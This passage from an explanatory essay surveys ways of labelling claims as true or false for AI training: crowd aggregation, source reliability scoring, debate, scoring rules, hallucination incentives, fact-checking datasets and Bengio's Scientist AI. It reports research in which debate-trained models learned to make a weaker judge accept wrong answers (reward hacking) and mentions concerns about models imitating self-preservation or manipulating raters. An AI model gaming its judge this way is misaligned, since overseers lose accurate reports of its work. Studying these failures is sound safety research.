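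1. **Guess the truths.** For each statement, take the share of labellers who marked it "true" as a first estimate of the probability that it is true.
2. **Estimate each labeller's error rates.** Compare her labels with the guesses to find *a*, the share of true statements that she marks "false", and *b*, the share of false statements that she marks "true". A statement with an 80% probability of being true counts as 0.8 of a true statement and 0.2 of a false one.
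3. **Reweight the labels.** Start with the odds that a statement in this dataset is true. Multiply them by (1 − *a*)/*b* for each labeller who marked it "true", and by *a*/(1 − *b*) for each who marked it "false". Convert the resulting odds back into a probability.
4. **Repeat** steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The truths in this method are *latent variables*, which means that they never appear in the data and someone has to infer their values.

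Suppose Ann is right 95% of the time, Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time, and half the statements in the dataset are true. If Ann marks a statement "true" and the other two mark it "false", the odds that it is true are 19 × ⅔ × ⅔, or about 8.4 to 1, so there is an 89% chance that the majority is wrong. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that when labellers make independent errors and someone knows their accuracies, the best possible rule weights each vote by log[*x*/(1 − *x*)], where *x* is the labeller's accuracy. Under this rule, Ann's vote counts about seven times as much as Ben's.

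The accuracies come from how often the labellers agree. Two labellers with accuracies *x* and *y* agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent and equally likely on true and false statements,

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2*x* − 1)(2*y* − 1).

Ann agrees with Ben on 59% of statements and with Carl on 59%, while Ben and Carl agree on 52%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.18 for each of Ann's pairings and 0.04 for Ben and Carl. Multiplying Ann's two values and dividing by Ben and Carl's gives (2*x* − 1)² = 0.81, where *x* is Ann's accuracy. So Ann is right either 95% or 5% of the time.

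No amount of this kind of data can show which solution is correct. In the second solution, Ann is nearly always wrong, Ben and Carl are wrong 60% of the time, and every statement has the opposite truth value. The same ambiguity arises when a labeller's two error rates, *a* and *b*, differ. Swapping every statement's truth value and replacing each *a* with 1 − *b* and each *b* with 1 − *a* leaves the probability of every pattern of labels unchanged.

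The method therefore needs an assumption from outside the data, usually that labellers are on the whole better than chance. One way to build this in is to start from the majority's answers. The version in *SkillAggregation* (2024) starts every labeller's accuracy between 0.5 and 1. Another option is to add some trusted labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to labels from two language models, starting from 400 items that people had labelled and a favourable prior on the models' accuracy. The human labels mattered a good deal because two labellers have only one rate of agreement between them, which isn't enough to work out two accuracies.

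Assuming that labellers are better than chance is much weaker than assuming that any of them is infallible. The assumption that their errors are independent is more troublesome. If most labellers of the 1,000 health statements believe that antibiotics cure colds but are right about everything else, a labeller who marks all 1,000 correctly will seem to be wrong about the 100 on antibiotics. The method will estimate her accuracy at about 90% and rank her below the labellers who hold the false belief. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, Gao and Zhou (2013) proved how quickly the estimates improve with more data, but their comparison with majority voting found pitfalls as well as advantages.

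### Rating sources by their facts

The same reasoning works for web pages. A page is probably reliable if its facts are correct, and a fact is probably correct if reliable pages state it. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) used this mutual dependence to score the reliability of 119 million pages at Google. They wanted an alternative to link-based measures, which mostly capture popularity and tend to rank gossip sites highly.

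A page's accuracy here is the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct. The basic procedure starts every source at the same accuracy, such as 0.8, and estimates the probability of each claimed fact. It then resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the facts it claims, and repeats these two steps.

Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers. The basic model assumes that a source of accuracy *A*, when it errs, is equally likely to give any of *n* wrong values, so each has a probability of (1 − *A*)/*n*. With *A* = 0.8 and ten possible wrong nationalities, one page's claim favours the nationality it states over any particular alternative by 0.8/0.02, or 40 to 1. With only one possible wrong answer, the figure is 4 to 1. The stronger evidence depends on wrong pages giving different answers, which they won't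 if they all repeat one rumour. A later version of the model replaces the assumption that wrong values are equally likely with how common each value actually is.

Software had to extract the facts from the pages, and it made far more mistakes than the pages did. Dong and colleagues give the example of eight pages, of which four gave Barack Obama's nationality as American, two gave it as Kenyan, and two didn't mention it. Five extraction programs produced a total of 12 readings of "USA" and 12 of "Kenya", which looks like a tie. But three of the programs mostly agreed with one another, so the other two were probably misreading the pages. Dong and colleagues therefore estimated the programs' error rates separately from the pages' to avoid blaming a page for a program's mistake.

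A developer could use scores like these to give truth labels to whole sources with little effort, but copying is a serious weakness. If a hundred sites take a false date from one encyclopedia article, the method counts a hundred confirmations and raises the score of every site that copied it. Earlier papers had discussed how to detect copying, but Dong and colleagues described applying those methods to billions of sources as an open problem. They also showed how to choose the starting accuracies by comparing pages with Freebase, an existing database of facts, so that the procedure would settle on a good solution. Their system didn't need an authority on every fact, but it benefited from a fairly reliable starting point.

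### When a minority knows better

All these methods struggle when most people are wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, presumably because they knew it as a large, historic city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting answers by confidence didn't help, because those who answered yes were about as confident as those who answered no.

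Prelec and colleagues also asked people to predict how others would answer, and then chose the *surprisingly popular* answer, meaning the one that was more popular than predicted. According to RetailWire, about a third of a group of MIT students correctly answered "no" to the Philadelphia question, but the group had expected only 23% to do so, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

Their explanation compares two possible worlds. Suppose that in the actual world, where Philadelphia isn't the capital, 60% of people say that it is. In a world where it was the capital, 90% would say so. People know roughly how others would answer in each world but not which world they are in, so their predictions of the "yes" share average somewhere between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, so "yes" is less common than predicted. If Philadelphia were the capital, the share would be 90% and "yes"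 would be more common than predicted. A majority vote gives "yes" in both worlds.

Over 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. People in the general knowledge test usually predicted that the votes would split almost evenly, so their predictions added little information to the votes themselves.

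A test on art prices shows how the surprisingly popular method can correct a group that is too cautious. When a work was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, and the majority of a panel did so only 10% of the time. Expensive works are rare, so each professional sensibly leaned towards a low price, and majority voting counted that same reason once for every panel member. The surprisingly popular method in effect required only about 25% of the votes for a high price, instead of 50%.

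The method needs a minority who know the right answer, and it works best when they also know that most people don't. A doctor labelling a statement about antibiotics and colds probably fits this description. The method wouldn't have helped with leeches in the sixteenth century, when hardly anyone had evidence against them. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong. They also warn that on controversial subjects people could cheat, for example by predicting a low vote for the answer they want to win.

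Ai and colleagues report that, for groups of language models, the surprisingly popular method does no better than majority voting. Their proof assumes that the models' errors are independent, and they suggest that models have weaker systematic biases than crowds of people do. But they estimated each model's predictions of the others' answers from how often the models' answers matched, rather than asking the models what others would say. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a model could recognise that a misconception is popular.

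### Agreement between opposing sides

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, handles disputed subjects differently. Users write notes on posts that may be misleading, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both rate it well. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the model for the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

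predicted rating = μ + *i*(*u*) + *i*(*n*) + *f*(*u*) × *f*(*n*).

- **μ** is how favourable ratings are in general.
- ***i*(*u*)** is how lenient this user is.
- ***i*(*n*)** is how helpful the note is after allowing for the other terms.
- ***f*(*u*)** and ***f*(*n*)** are the user's and the note's positions on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side.

The model infers raters' positions from who rates which notes alike, without being given any information about their politics. Training penalises large values of *i* five times as heavily as large values of *f*, so the model attributes a rating to viewpoint where it can. A note counts as helpful if *i*(*n*) is at least 0.40.

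Suppose that μ is 0.3, that users are equally lenient, and that 80% of them are at +1 on the scale and 20% at −1. Everyone at +1 rates the first note helpful (1) and everyone at −1 rates it unhelpful (0). If we ignore the penalties, *i*(*n*) = 0.2 and *f*(*n*) = 0.5 fit these ratings exactly, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. For a second note, 80% of the users on each side rate it helpful, which gives *i*(*n*) = 0.5 and *f*(*n*) = 0. Both notes get 80% helpful ratings overall, but X would publish only the second.

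The notes that get through seem to be accurate, at least on some subjects. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Matthew Allen and colleagues checked a sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% entirely accurate. Vaccines are a good test because they are politically divisive, but medical evidence can settle many questions about them, which isn't true of everything people argue about on X.

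Coverage is much worse. Later in 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of X, looked at 283 misleading posts about the American election. For 209 of them (74%), somebody had written an accurate note that X wasn't showing to all its users. Some notes aren't shown to everyone because one side dislikes them, and others because too few people rate them. In the system's first months, when it was called Birdwatch, half of the notes had about four ratings or fewer, and *Birdwatch* (2022) describes the resulting estimates as noisy.

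A developer who took truth labels from such a system would get fairly reliable labels on an unrepresentative set of claims, because the most divisive falsehoods would often have no label. The model also places people on a single scale, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out, so it can only detect agreement across the main division among its users. People on both sides of that division probably believe the antibiotics myth, and both could rate a note that repeated it highly.

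### Debate before a less informed judge

Votes and ratings combine opinions people already have. In a *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed for AI systems in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge decides between them. The judge doesn't need to know the answer if one debater can point out what is wrong with the other's case. The method relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones.

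Debate should help labellers correct mistakes they share, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge picked a statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again.

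People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate. When a single model argued for one answer, which might be the wrong one, accuracy didn't improve (51% before, 49% after). An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), had a similar result with claims about COVID-19, where debate raised accuracy by 6.9 points and a single adviser lowered it by 1.3. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote after the debate raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, the best result for human judges. Despite this improvement, the vote was still wrong 35% of the time, which makes it a poor labeller.

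Language models gained less as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. No way of combining several model judges significantly improved the group's accuracy. When similar judges discussed a case among themselves, a judge who initially disagreed with all the others was more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In more diverse groups, the opposite was true.

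Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a plausible explanation for such mixed results. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised its objections rather than checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit, so a developer could save money by leaving out the rebuttals.

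Style can also mislead judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative rhetoric in debates about detective stories moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

This matters more when developers train models to win debates, because a model can then learn whatever tricks work on the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model soon learned to make it accept wrong answers. When the model also learned to act as a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on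 the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. But without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, even against correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues had to cap its critiques at 150 words or fewer, and they think debate training probably teaches models to fool the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

### When the labellers are language models

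Models now do a lot of labelling, and asking ten of them costs much less than asking ten people. Whether ten models are more reliable than one depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one collection, with 71 models and four options per question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have given 33%. In another collection, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

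Some of this agreement is probably an artefact of wrong answer keys. The questions came from MMLU, the benchmark in which Gema and colleagues found faults in more than 6% of items. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error. The best models make the fewest real errors, so wrong keys would inflate their measured agreement the most. But faulty questions are unlikely to explain the agreement among weaker models, which also get a large share of the sound questions wrong.

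Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper concludes that the group as a whole "knows" the answer because at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is weak evidence. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right about 99% of the time. A developer also cannot simply use the best model, because identifying it requires some labels that are already known to be correct.

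Pooling helps when models make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had a group of different models choose among 12 candidate answers to each question. On every benchmark in the paper's main comparison, the group's consensus choices were better than those of a single checker model, which the paper attributes to differences in the models' errors. It also calculates the lowest error rate that consensus can reach, which is set by the errors the models share.

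Shared errors also matter when one model grades another's work. Kim and colleagues used single models in place of the answer key and found that these judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own company. A judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. If a developer uses such a judge to produce truth labels, it will label as "true" the errors it shares with the model in training.

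A developer may get more accurate labels by using some labellers who are less accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose three models are each right 90% of the time but always make the same errors. Their majority vote is also right 90% of the time. If the developer replaces two of them with people who are each right only 80% of the time, but whose errors are independent of the remaining model's and of each other's, the majority vote is right about 93% of the time.

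## Must every text be marked either true or false?

A labeller who has to choose between "true" and "false" will sometimes have to guess, and asking more labellers may only add more guesses. Neither label alone fits a sentence like "Unemployment is rising", which can be true in Spain and false in Japan, or a biography that gets the birthplace right and the dates wrong. But labellers don't have to be limited to these two options. Trott's scheme already has an "unknown" label and allows for a "mixed" one, and dataset builders have found several other ways to avoid forcing the choice.

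### Splitting a passage into single claims

*FActScore* (2023) scores long answers from language models by splitting each answer into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and calculating the share that a chosen source supports. The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes and discovered penicillin" makes four claims, about her birthplace, her year of birth, her prizes and penicillin. Only the last is false, so the sentence scores 75%. If a labeller had to give the whole sentence one verdict, marking it "false" would also count against the three true claims.

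This problem gets worse with length. If each claim in a passage has an independent 95% chance of being true, a passage of ten claims has about a 60% chance of being entirely true.

Splitting a text into claims also has drawbacks. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the method: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source never contradicts itself. The second assumption is often wrong. A leaflet with nineteen correct statements about a drug and a tenfold error in the dose would score 95%. A model can also raise its score by making fewer claims, as *FActScore* acknowledges.

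Splitting can also miss what a passage implies as a whole. The governor who correctly said that unemployment had halved, but didn't mention that a national recovery caused most of the fall, would score 100%.

### Adding a date or a place

Some claims need more context before anyone can judge them. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) uses 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. One was "we have 21 million unemployed", which leaves out who "we" are. A labeller first rewrote each claim to include any missing context from the fact-checkers' article, and recorded who made it, when, and which place it concerned. Other labellers then judged the rewritten claim.

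The annotators could search only for documents published before the claim. This limit makes sense for testing fact-checking systems, which have to work with the evidence available at the time. A developer who wants to know whether the claim is true should use later evidence as well.

Adding a date to a claim can also explain why its label seems to stop being correct. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, give the example of a sentence about Osama bin Laden funding fighters against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. They suggest that labellers would have called him a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001, and that both labels were valid in their time. If the question is how people regarded him, the two labels are different claims because they refer to different dates. But adding a date doesn't correct a label that was wrong from the start, such as "true" for the claim that leeches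 cured fevers in the sixteenth century.

### "Unknown" and "mixed"

Trott's "unknown" label covers paragraphs nobody has read, claims that somebody investigated without reaching an answer, and novels, questions and recipes, which mostly don't make factual claims. Nearly all the text would be unread, so a model would learn to associate "unknown" with ordinary writing rather than with open questions. A developer could avoid this by using three labels: "not checked", "checked but unsettled" and "makes no factual claim".

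The label "mixed" suits the sentence about Marie Curie, but the model can't learn from it which part is false. The label is probably most useful when splitting the text would be too expensive.

Extra options also tempt labellers to skip the work, since a labeller paid by the item can earn the most by marking everything "unknown". If the developer instead pays only for correct verdicts, the labeller should never choose "unknown", even when she has no idea. The developer needs a payment rule under which she does best by reporting how sure she is.

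### Probabilities instead of verdicts

A *soft label* is a probability or a spread of judgements instead of a single verdict. Suppose a labeller thinks that a claim is 70% likely to be true and writes 0.7. The usual loss for a classifier that gives the claim a probability *q* then becomes

−0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*),

which is lowest at *q* = 0.7. The classifier learns that the claim is probably true, and also learns how much doubt the labeller had, which a plain "true" would have hidden.

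A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring stated probabilities under which people get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. Squared error is one example. If a labeller states *q*, her error is (1 − *q*)² if the claim turns out to be true and *q*² if it turns out to be false. If she really believes that the probability is *p*, she expects an error of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

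She can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *q* = *p*, so she does best by stating *p*. Scoring by plain distance, 1 − *q* or *q*, doesn't have this property. The table shows the expected score under both rules for a labeller who believes a claim is 70% likely to be true.

| Probability she states | Expected squared error | Expected plain error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
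| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under squared error, she loses by exaggerating or by playing down her confidence. Under plain error, she should claim to be certain.

Under either rule, the developer needs an answer to score the labeller against. If that answer is the majority's verdict, the labeller does best by predicting the majority. A doctor may be certain that antibiotics don't cure colds but think there is a 90% chance that most of the other labellers believe they do. Her best answer is then to give "antibiotics cure colds" a 90% chance of being true. Like an evaluation simulator, she is predicting the evaluators' verdict instead of reporting her own belief. To avoid this, the developer could score her on a few hidden items whose answers don't depend on the other labellers.

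For the same reason, the share of labellers who say "true" isn't the probability that a claim is true. In the leeches example, a soft label of 0.95 would accurately report the share of labellers who said "true", but it would be far too high as the probability that the claim is true.

### When "I don't know" earns nothing

Language models face much the same incentives as labellers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the way developers score models encourages *hallucinations*, plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know"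 and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

They propose writing the scoring into the question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*). A model with a chance *c* of being right expects

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer, while one that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points and should decline.

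Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, using the SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. To reduce hallucinations, they used a simple method in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about the headline score would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring, the method improved every model's score at every penalty, including a penalty of zero, for which they changed the method to choose the better of the two answers. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

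That experiment didn't train any model under the new scoring. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) came closer by rewarding models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models.

Some replies discuss how much of the problem the incentive explains. A model can give a wrong date because it lacks the right one or because it gains by guessing, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes without measuring them separately. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the argument strongest for multiple-choice questions, where even a random guess has a fair chance of being right. On open questions, a model needs some idea of the answer before guessing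 is worth much. A random guess at a stranger's birthday still earns more than zero on average, but only 1/365 of a point.

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, replied that the changes could greatly increase companies' costs and that users might leave if ChatGPT admitted ignorance even 30% of the time, according to *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*. These are reasons to doubt that companies will make the changes, but not that the changes would work. A developer could also set *t* low for trivia and high for medical advice, so that users would see "I don't know" mainly where a wrong answer could hurt them.

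Kalai and colleagues also show a limit on what truth labels can do in pretraining. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but even if every sentence in the training text is true, nothing in a person's name indicates their birthday. A model that predicts text well will learn that a date belongs in the sentence, and will give some probability to many wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, at least about 20% of the model's answers about birthdays should be hallucinated.

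Putting a "true" token in front of each sentence wouldn't supply the missing dates, even if every label were correct. But the bound applies to models straight out of pretraining. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer, and a program that answered only from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

### Judging support instead of truth

Developers can also use factual consistency labels, which record whether a source supports a claim. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) collected such labels for 185,445 short claims that workers had written by rephrasing or altering sentences from Wikipedia. Labellers marked each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info", and selected the sentences that supported or refuted it, if there were any. They were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. At that rate, labelling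 the whole set once would take roughly 8,000 hours.

When five labellers judged the same 7,506 claims, their agreement (kappa) was 0.68. Thorne and colleagues then checked 227 examples themselves and found only four wrong labels. More often, the label was right but the sentences selected as evidence didn't fully support it.

They got this consistency partly by telling labellers to ignore what they knew about the world. For instance, a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer doesn't refute "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships. Under the rules, the correct label was "not enough info", although most people asked whether the claim was true would say no.

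Real claims are harder to label. Schlichtkrull and colleagues added a fourth class, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for claims on which sources disagree and for claims that are technically true but leave out important context. About 6% to 8% of their claims fell into it. One labeller gathered evidence as a set of questions and answers and gave a verdict. Another saw only the claim and that evidence, then gave a second verdict. If the verdicts differed, new labellers repeated the work, and if they differed again, the researchers dropped the claim. About a quarter of the claims needed the second round.

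When a second group gathered evidence for 100 of the claims from scratch, agreement was 0.50 on the version of kappa that FEVER used. It was 0.62 on another version, which suits datasets where one verdict is much more common than the others. A kappa of 0.62 corresponds to the same verdict on about 71% of claims.

The fourth class can also confuse labellers because it combines two faults, conflicting evidence and misleading claims. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) reports on a later competition, in which the instructions to human evaluators described the class as a claim with "both supporting and refuting evidence". The governor's claim about unemployment has no evidence against it, so an evaluator who followed those words could mark it "supported". Under the original definition, it belongs in the fourth class because it misleads.

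Developers have trained models on similar judgements. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) searched the web and wrote answers with references, so that human raters could check its claims against the quoted passages instead of doing their own research. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) attached a word-for-word quotation to its answers, and raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply to the question and whether the quotation supported it.

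Whether a passage supports a claim is a narrower question than whether the claim is true, and anyone with the claim and the passage can check the rater's answer. Two people who disagree about vaccines can still agree on whether a paragraph supports the claim a model attributes to it. Such labels require much less expertise and far less trust in the rater.

But a false source can support false claims. A sixteenth-century medical book supports "leeches cure fevers", and a company's advertising supports "drinking Red Bull gives you wings". "Supported" is the correct label for both. If the developer then treats "supported" as "true", the source's mistake becomes an error that all the labellers share, and careful labelling can't remove it. Systems that find their own sources can also earn approval by quoting the one page that supports their claim. AVeriTeC's labellers looked for evidence on both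 sides, but a rater who sees only the quotations a model chose can't tell what it left out.

The developer can reduce the damage by naming the source in the label. The label "Supported by Wikipedia in June 2017" remains correct even if Wikipedia was wrong. An even weaker label would record only that somebody made the claim.

### Disagreement that isn't error

All these schemes still expect one correct label for each item, even if that label is "mixed" or "not enough info", but sometimes more than one label is correct. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski looks at a dataset of online comments that people tagged with emotions. Five people tagged the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" in five different ways, including gratitude, admiration, and excitement with joy. "Approval" became the official label because two of them had included it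 among their tags, although the other three hadn't.

Aroyo and Welty found similar cases in medical text, where labellers had to say how a sentence relates two terms. Everyone agreed about "Antibiotics are the first line treatment for indications of typhus." They disagreed about a sentence saying that, with antibiotics in short supply during the Second World War, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. That sentence suggests that antibiotics treat typhus but doesn't clearly say so. The disagreement therefore helped distinguish the vague sentence from the clear one. For this reason, Aroyo and Welty recorded how many of about 15 labellers chose each relation, instead of keeping only the most popular one.

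They also argue that more detailed instructions produce agreement without improving the labels. One set of guidelines told labellers to treat geographic relations as fixed, so they had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in the capital in a sentence about her leaving it. Experts also did not do clearly better than the crowd, with an overall accuracy of 79% compared with the crowd's 81%. They often marked relations they knew to be real but that the sentence didn't express. FEVER's rule against using outside knowledge was meant to prevent this mistake.

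Aroyo and Welty conclude from these results that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus, but their evidence doesn't support this. Their labellers were deciding what a sentence expresses, and people can reasonably read a vague sentence in two ways. Whether antibiotics treat typhus is a different question, which has to be answered with clinical evidence rather than a vote. Their method also assumes that some labellers are simply wrong. It sets aside the least clear sentences, then flags labellers who regularly disagree with everyone else as low quality. Like the estimates of labeller reliability that depend on agreement, this could penalise the only person who knows the right answer.

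In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile develop the idea into a programme called *perspectivism*. In its weak form, developers collect many judgements of each item but may still combine them into one label. In its strong form, they keep all the judgements through training and testing. The simplest way to do this is to copy each item once for every label it received. If seven labellers say "true" and three say "false", the training data contains seven copies labelled "true" and three labelled "false", which has the same effect as a soft label of 0.7 for "true".

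The programme has a good deal of support. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from 2020 to 2025, call it a fallacy to treat human disagreement as technical noise. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* compared labels that account for disagreement with majority votes in experiments on four tasks, and concluded that measuring disagreement is essential for good labels. But the tasks were interpreting sounds, finding events in news and tweets, and identifying how medical terms in a sentence are related, so the results provide little evidence about claims that are plainly true or false.

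Cabitza and colleagues want to extend perspectivism to tasks that people usually consider objective, such as medical diagnosis. In one study they cite, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images. Cabitza and colleagues take this as a sign that the majority's labels represented the experts poorly. But ordinary mistakes could produce the same result. If 13 radiologists were each right 85% of the time and erred independently, each would agree with the majority about 85% of the time, and the majority would be right on more than 99% of images. A dissenting diagnosis may be worth keeping as a sign of a difficult case, but it isn't an equally good answer, because the patient either has the condition or doesn't.

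Strong perspectivism, which keeps every labeller's view, can preserve plain mistakes. If three labellers in ten believe that antibiotics cure colds, a majority vote removes the myth, while a model that answers in proportion to the labels repeats it 30% of the time. A model that gives each user the view of the labellers most like them would repeat it even more often to people who already believe it. But if seven in ten labellers believe the myth, a majority vote removes the right answer, while strong perspectivism at least keeps it in the data.

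Rewording a claim can help a developer tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. If two labellers disagree about whether unemployment is rising, but agree once she specifies a country, a period and a definition of unemployment, each may have been right about the claim as they first understood it. Labellers who disagree about whether antibiotics treat colds will probably still disagree however carefully she words the claim.

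## Can the data record who said something instead of whether it is true?

A labeller who marks a claim "supported by Wikipedia" has to judge whether the article supports it. The labeller needs much less judgement to record that the Flat Earth Society published a claim in 2025 that the earth is flat, and that record is correct even though the claim is false. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning nearly all training text into records like this.

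Their paper describes part of a design called Scientist AI. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal to build it. A Scientist AI would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues worry that a model trained to imitate human writing may also imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and that a model rewarded for people's approval will learn to influence them. If the training data presents text as something a person once said, the model can treat it as evidence to be explained rather than imitate it.

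### Two formats for training text

Bengio and colleagues call the conversion *contextualization*. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, used the livelier name "truthification", because the process turns text that may be false into statements that are true. Each record takes one of two formats:

- A **communication act** records that a particular source made a statement, and includes where and when.
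- **Factual syntax** is the format for statements about the world itself. A developer can use it for a measured value, the output of a program that somebody has run, or a proven theorem. It is also the format for hypotheses whose truth the model has to estimate.

The first three examples in this table come from the paper.

| Original text | Record | Format |
|---|---|---|
| "Hello!" | Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!" | Communication act |
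| "Red is the best color" | Yoshua Bengio said "Red is the best color" | Communication act |
| A claim on the Flat Earth Society's website | The Flat Earth Society stated this in 2025 | Communication act |
| 1024, the output of a program | The program returned 1024 | Factual syntax |

Anything doubtful becomes a communication act. In the talk, Bengio put even the claims in scientific papers in this category.

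The formats avoid one part of the standard objection, that labelling requires every text to have a definite truth value. A novel is neither true nor false, but it is true that Jane Austen published one in 1813. The formats also reduce the work, because a program can copy a web page's address and date much more easily than a labeller can check its contents.

But a model trained only on communication acts might learn only what people say. It would have little practice with factual syntax on subjects such as health or politics, where people write a lot but the data contain few measurements.

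### Making the truth of a claim explain why someone made it

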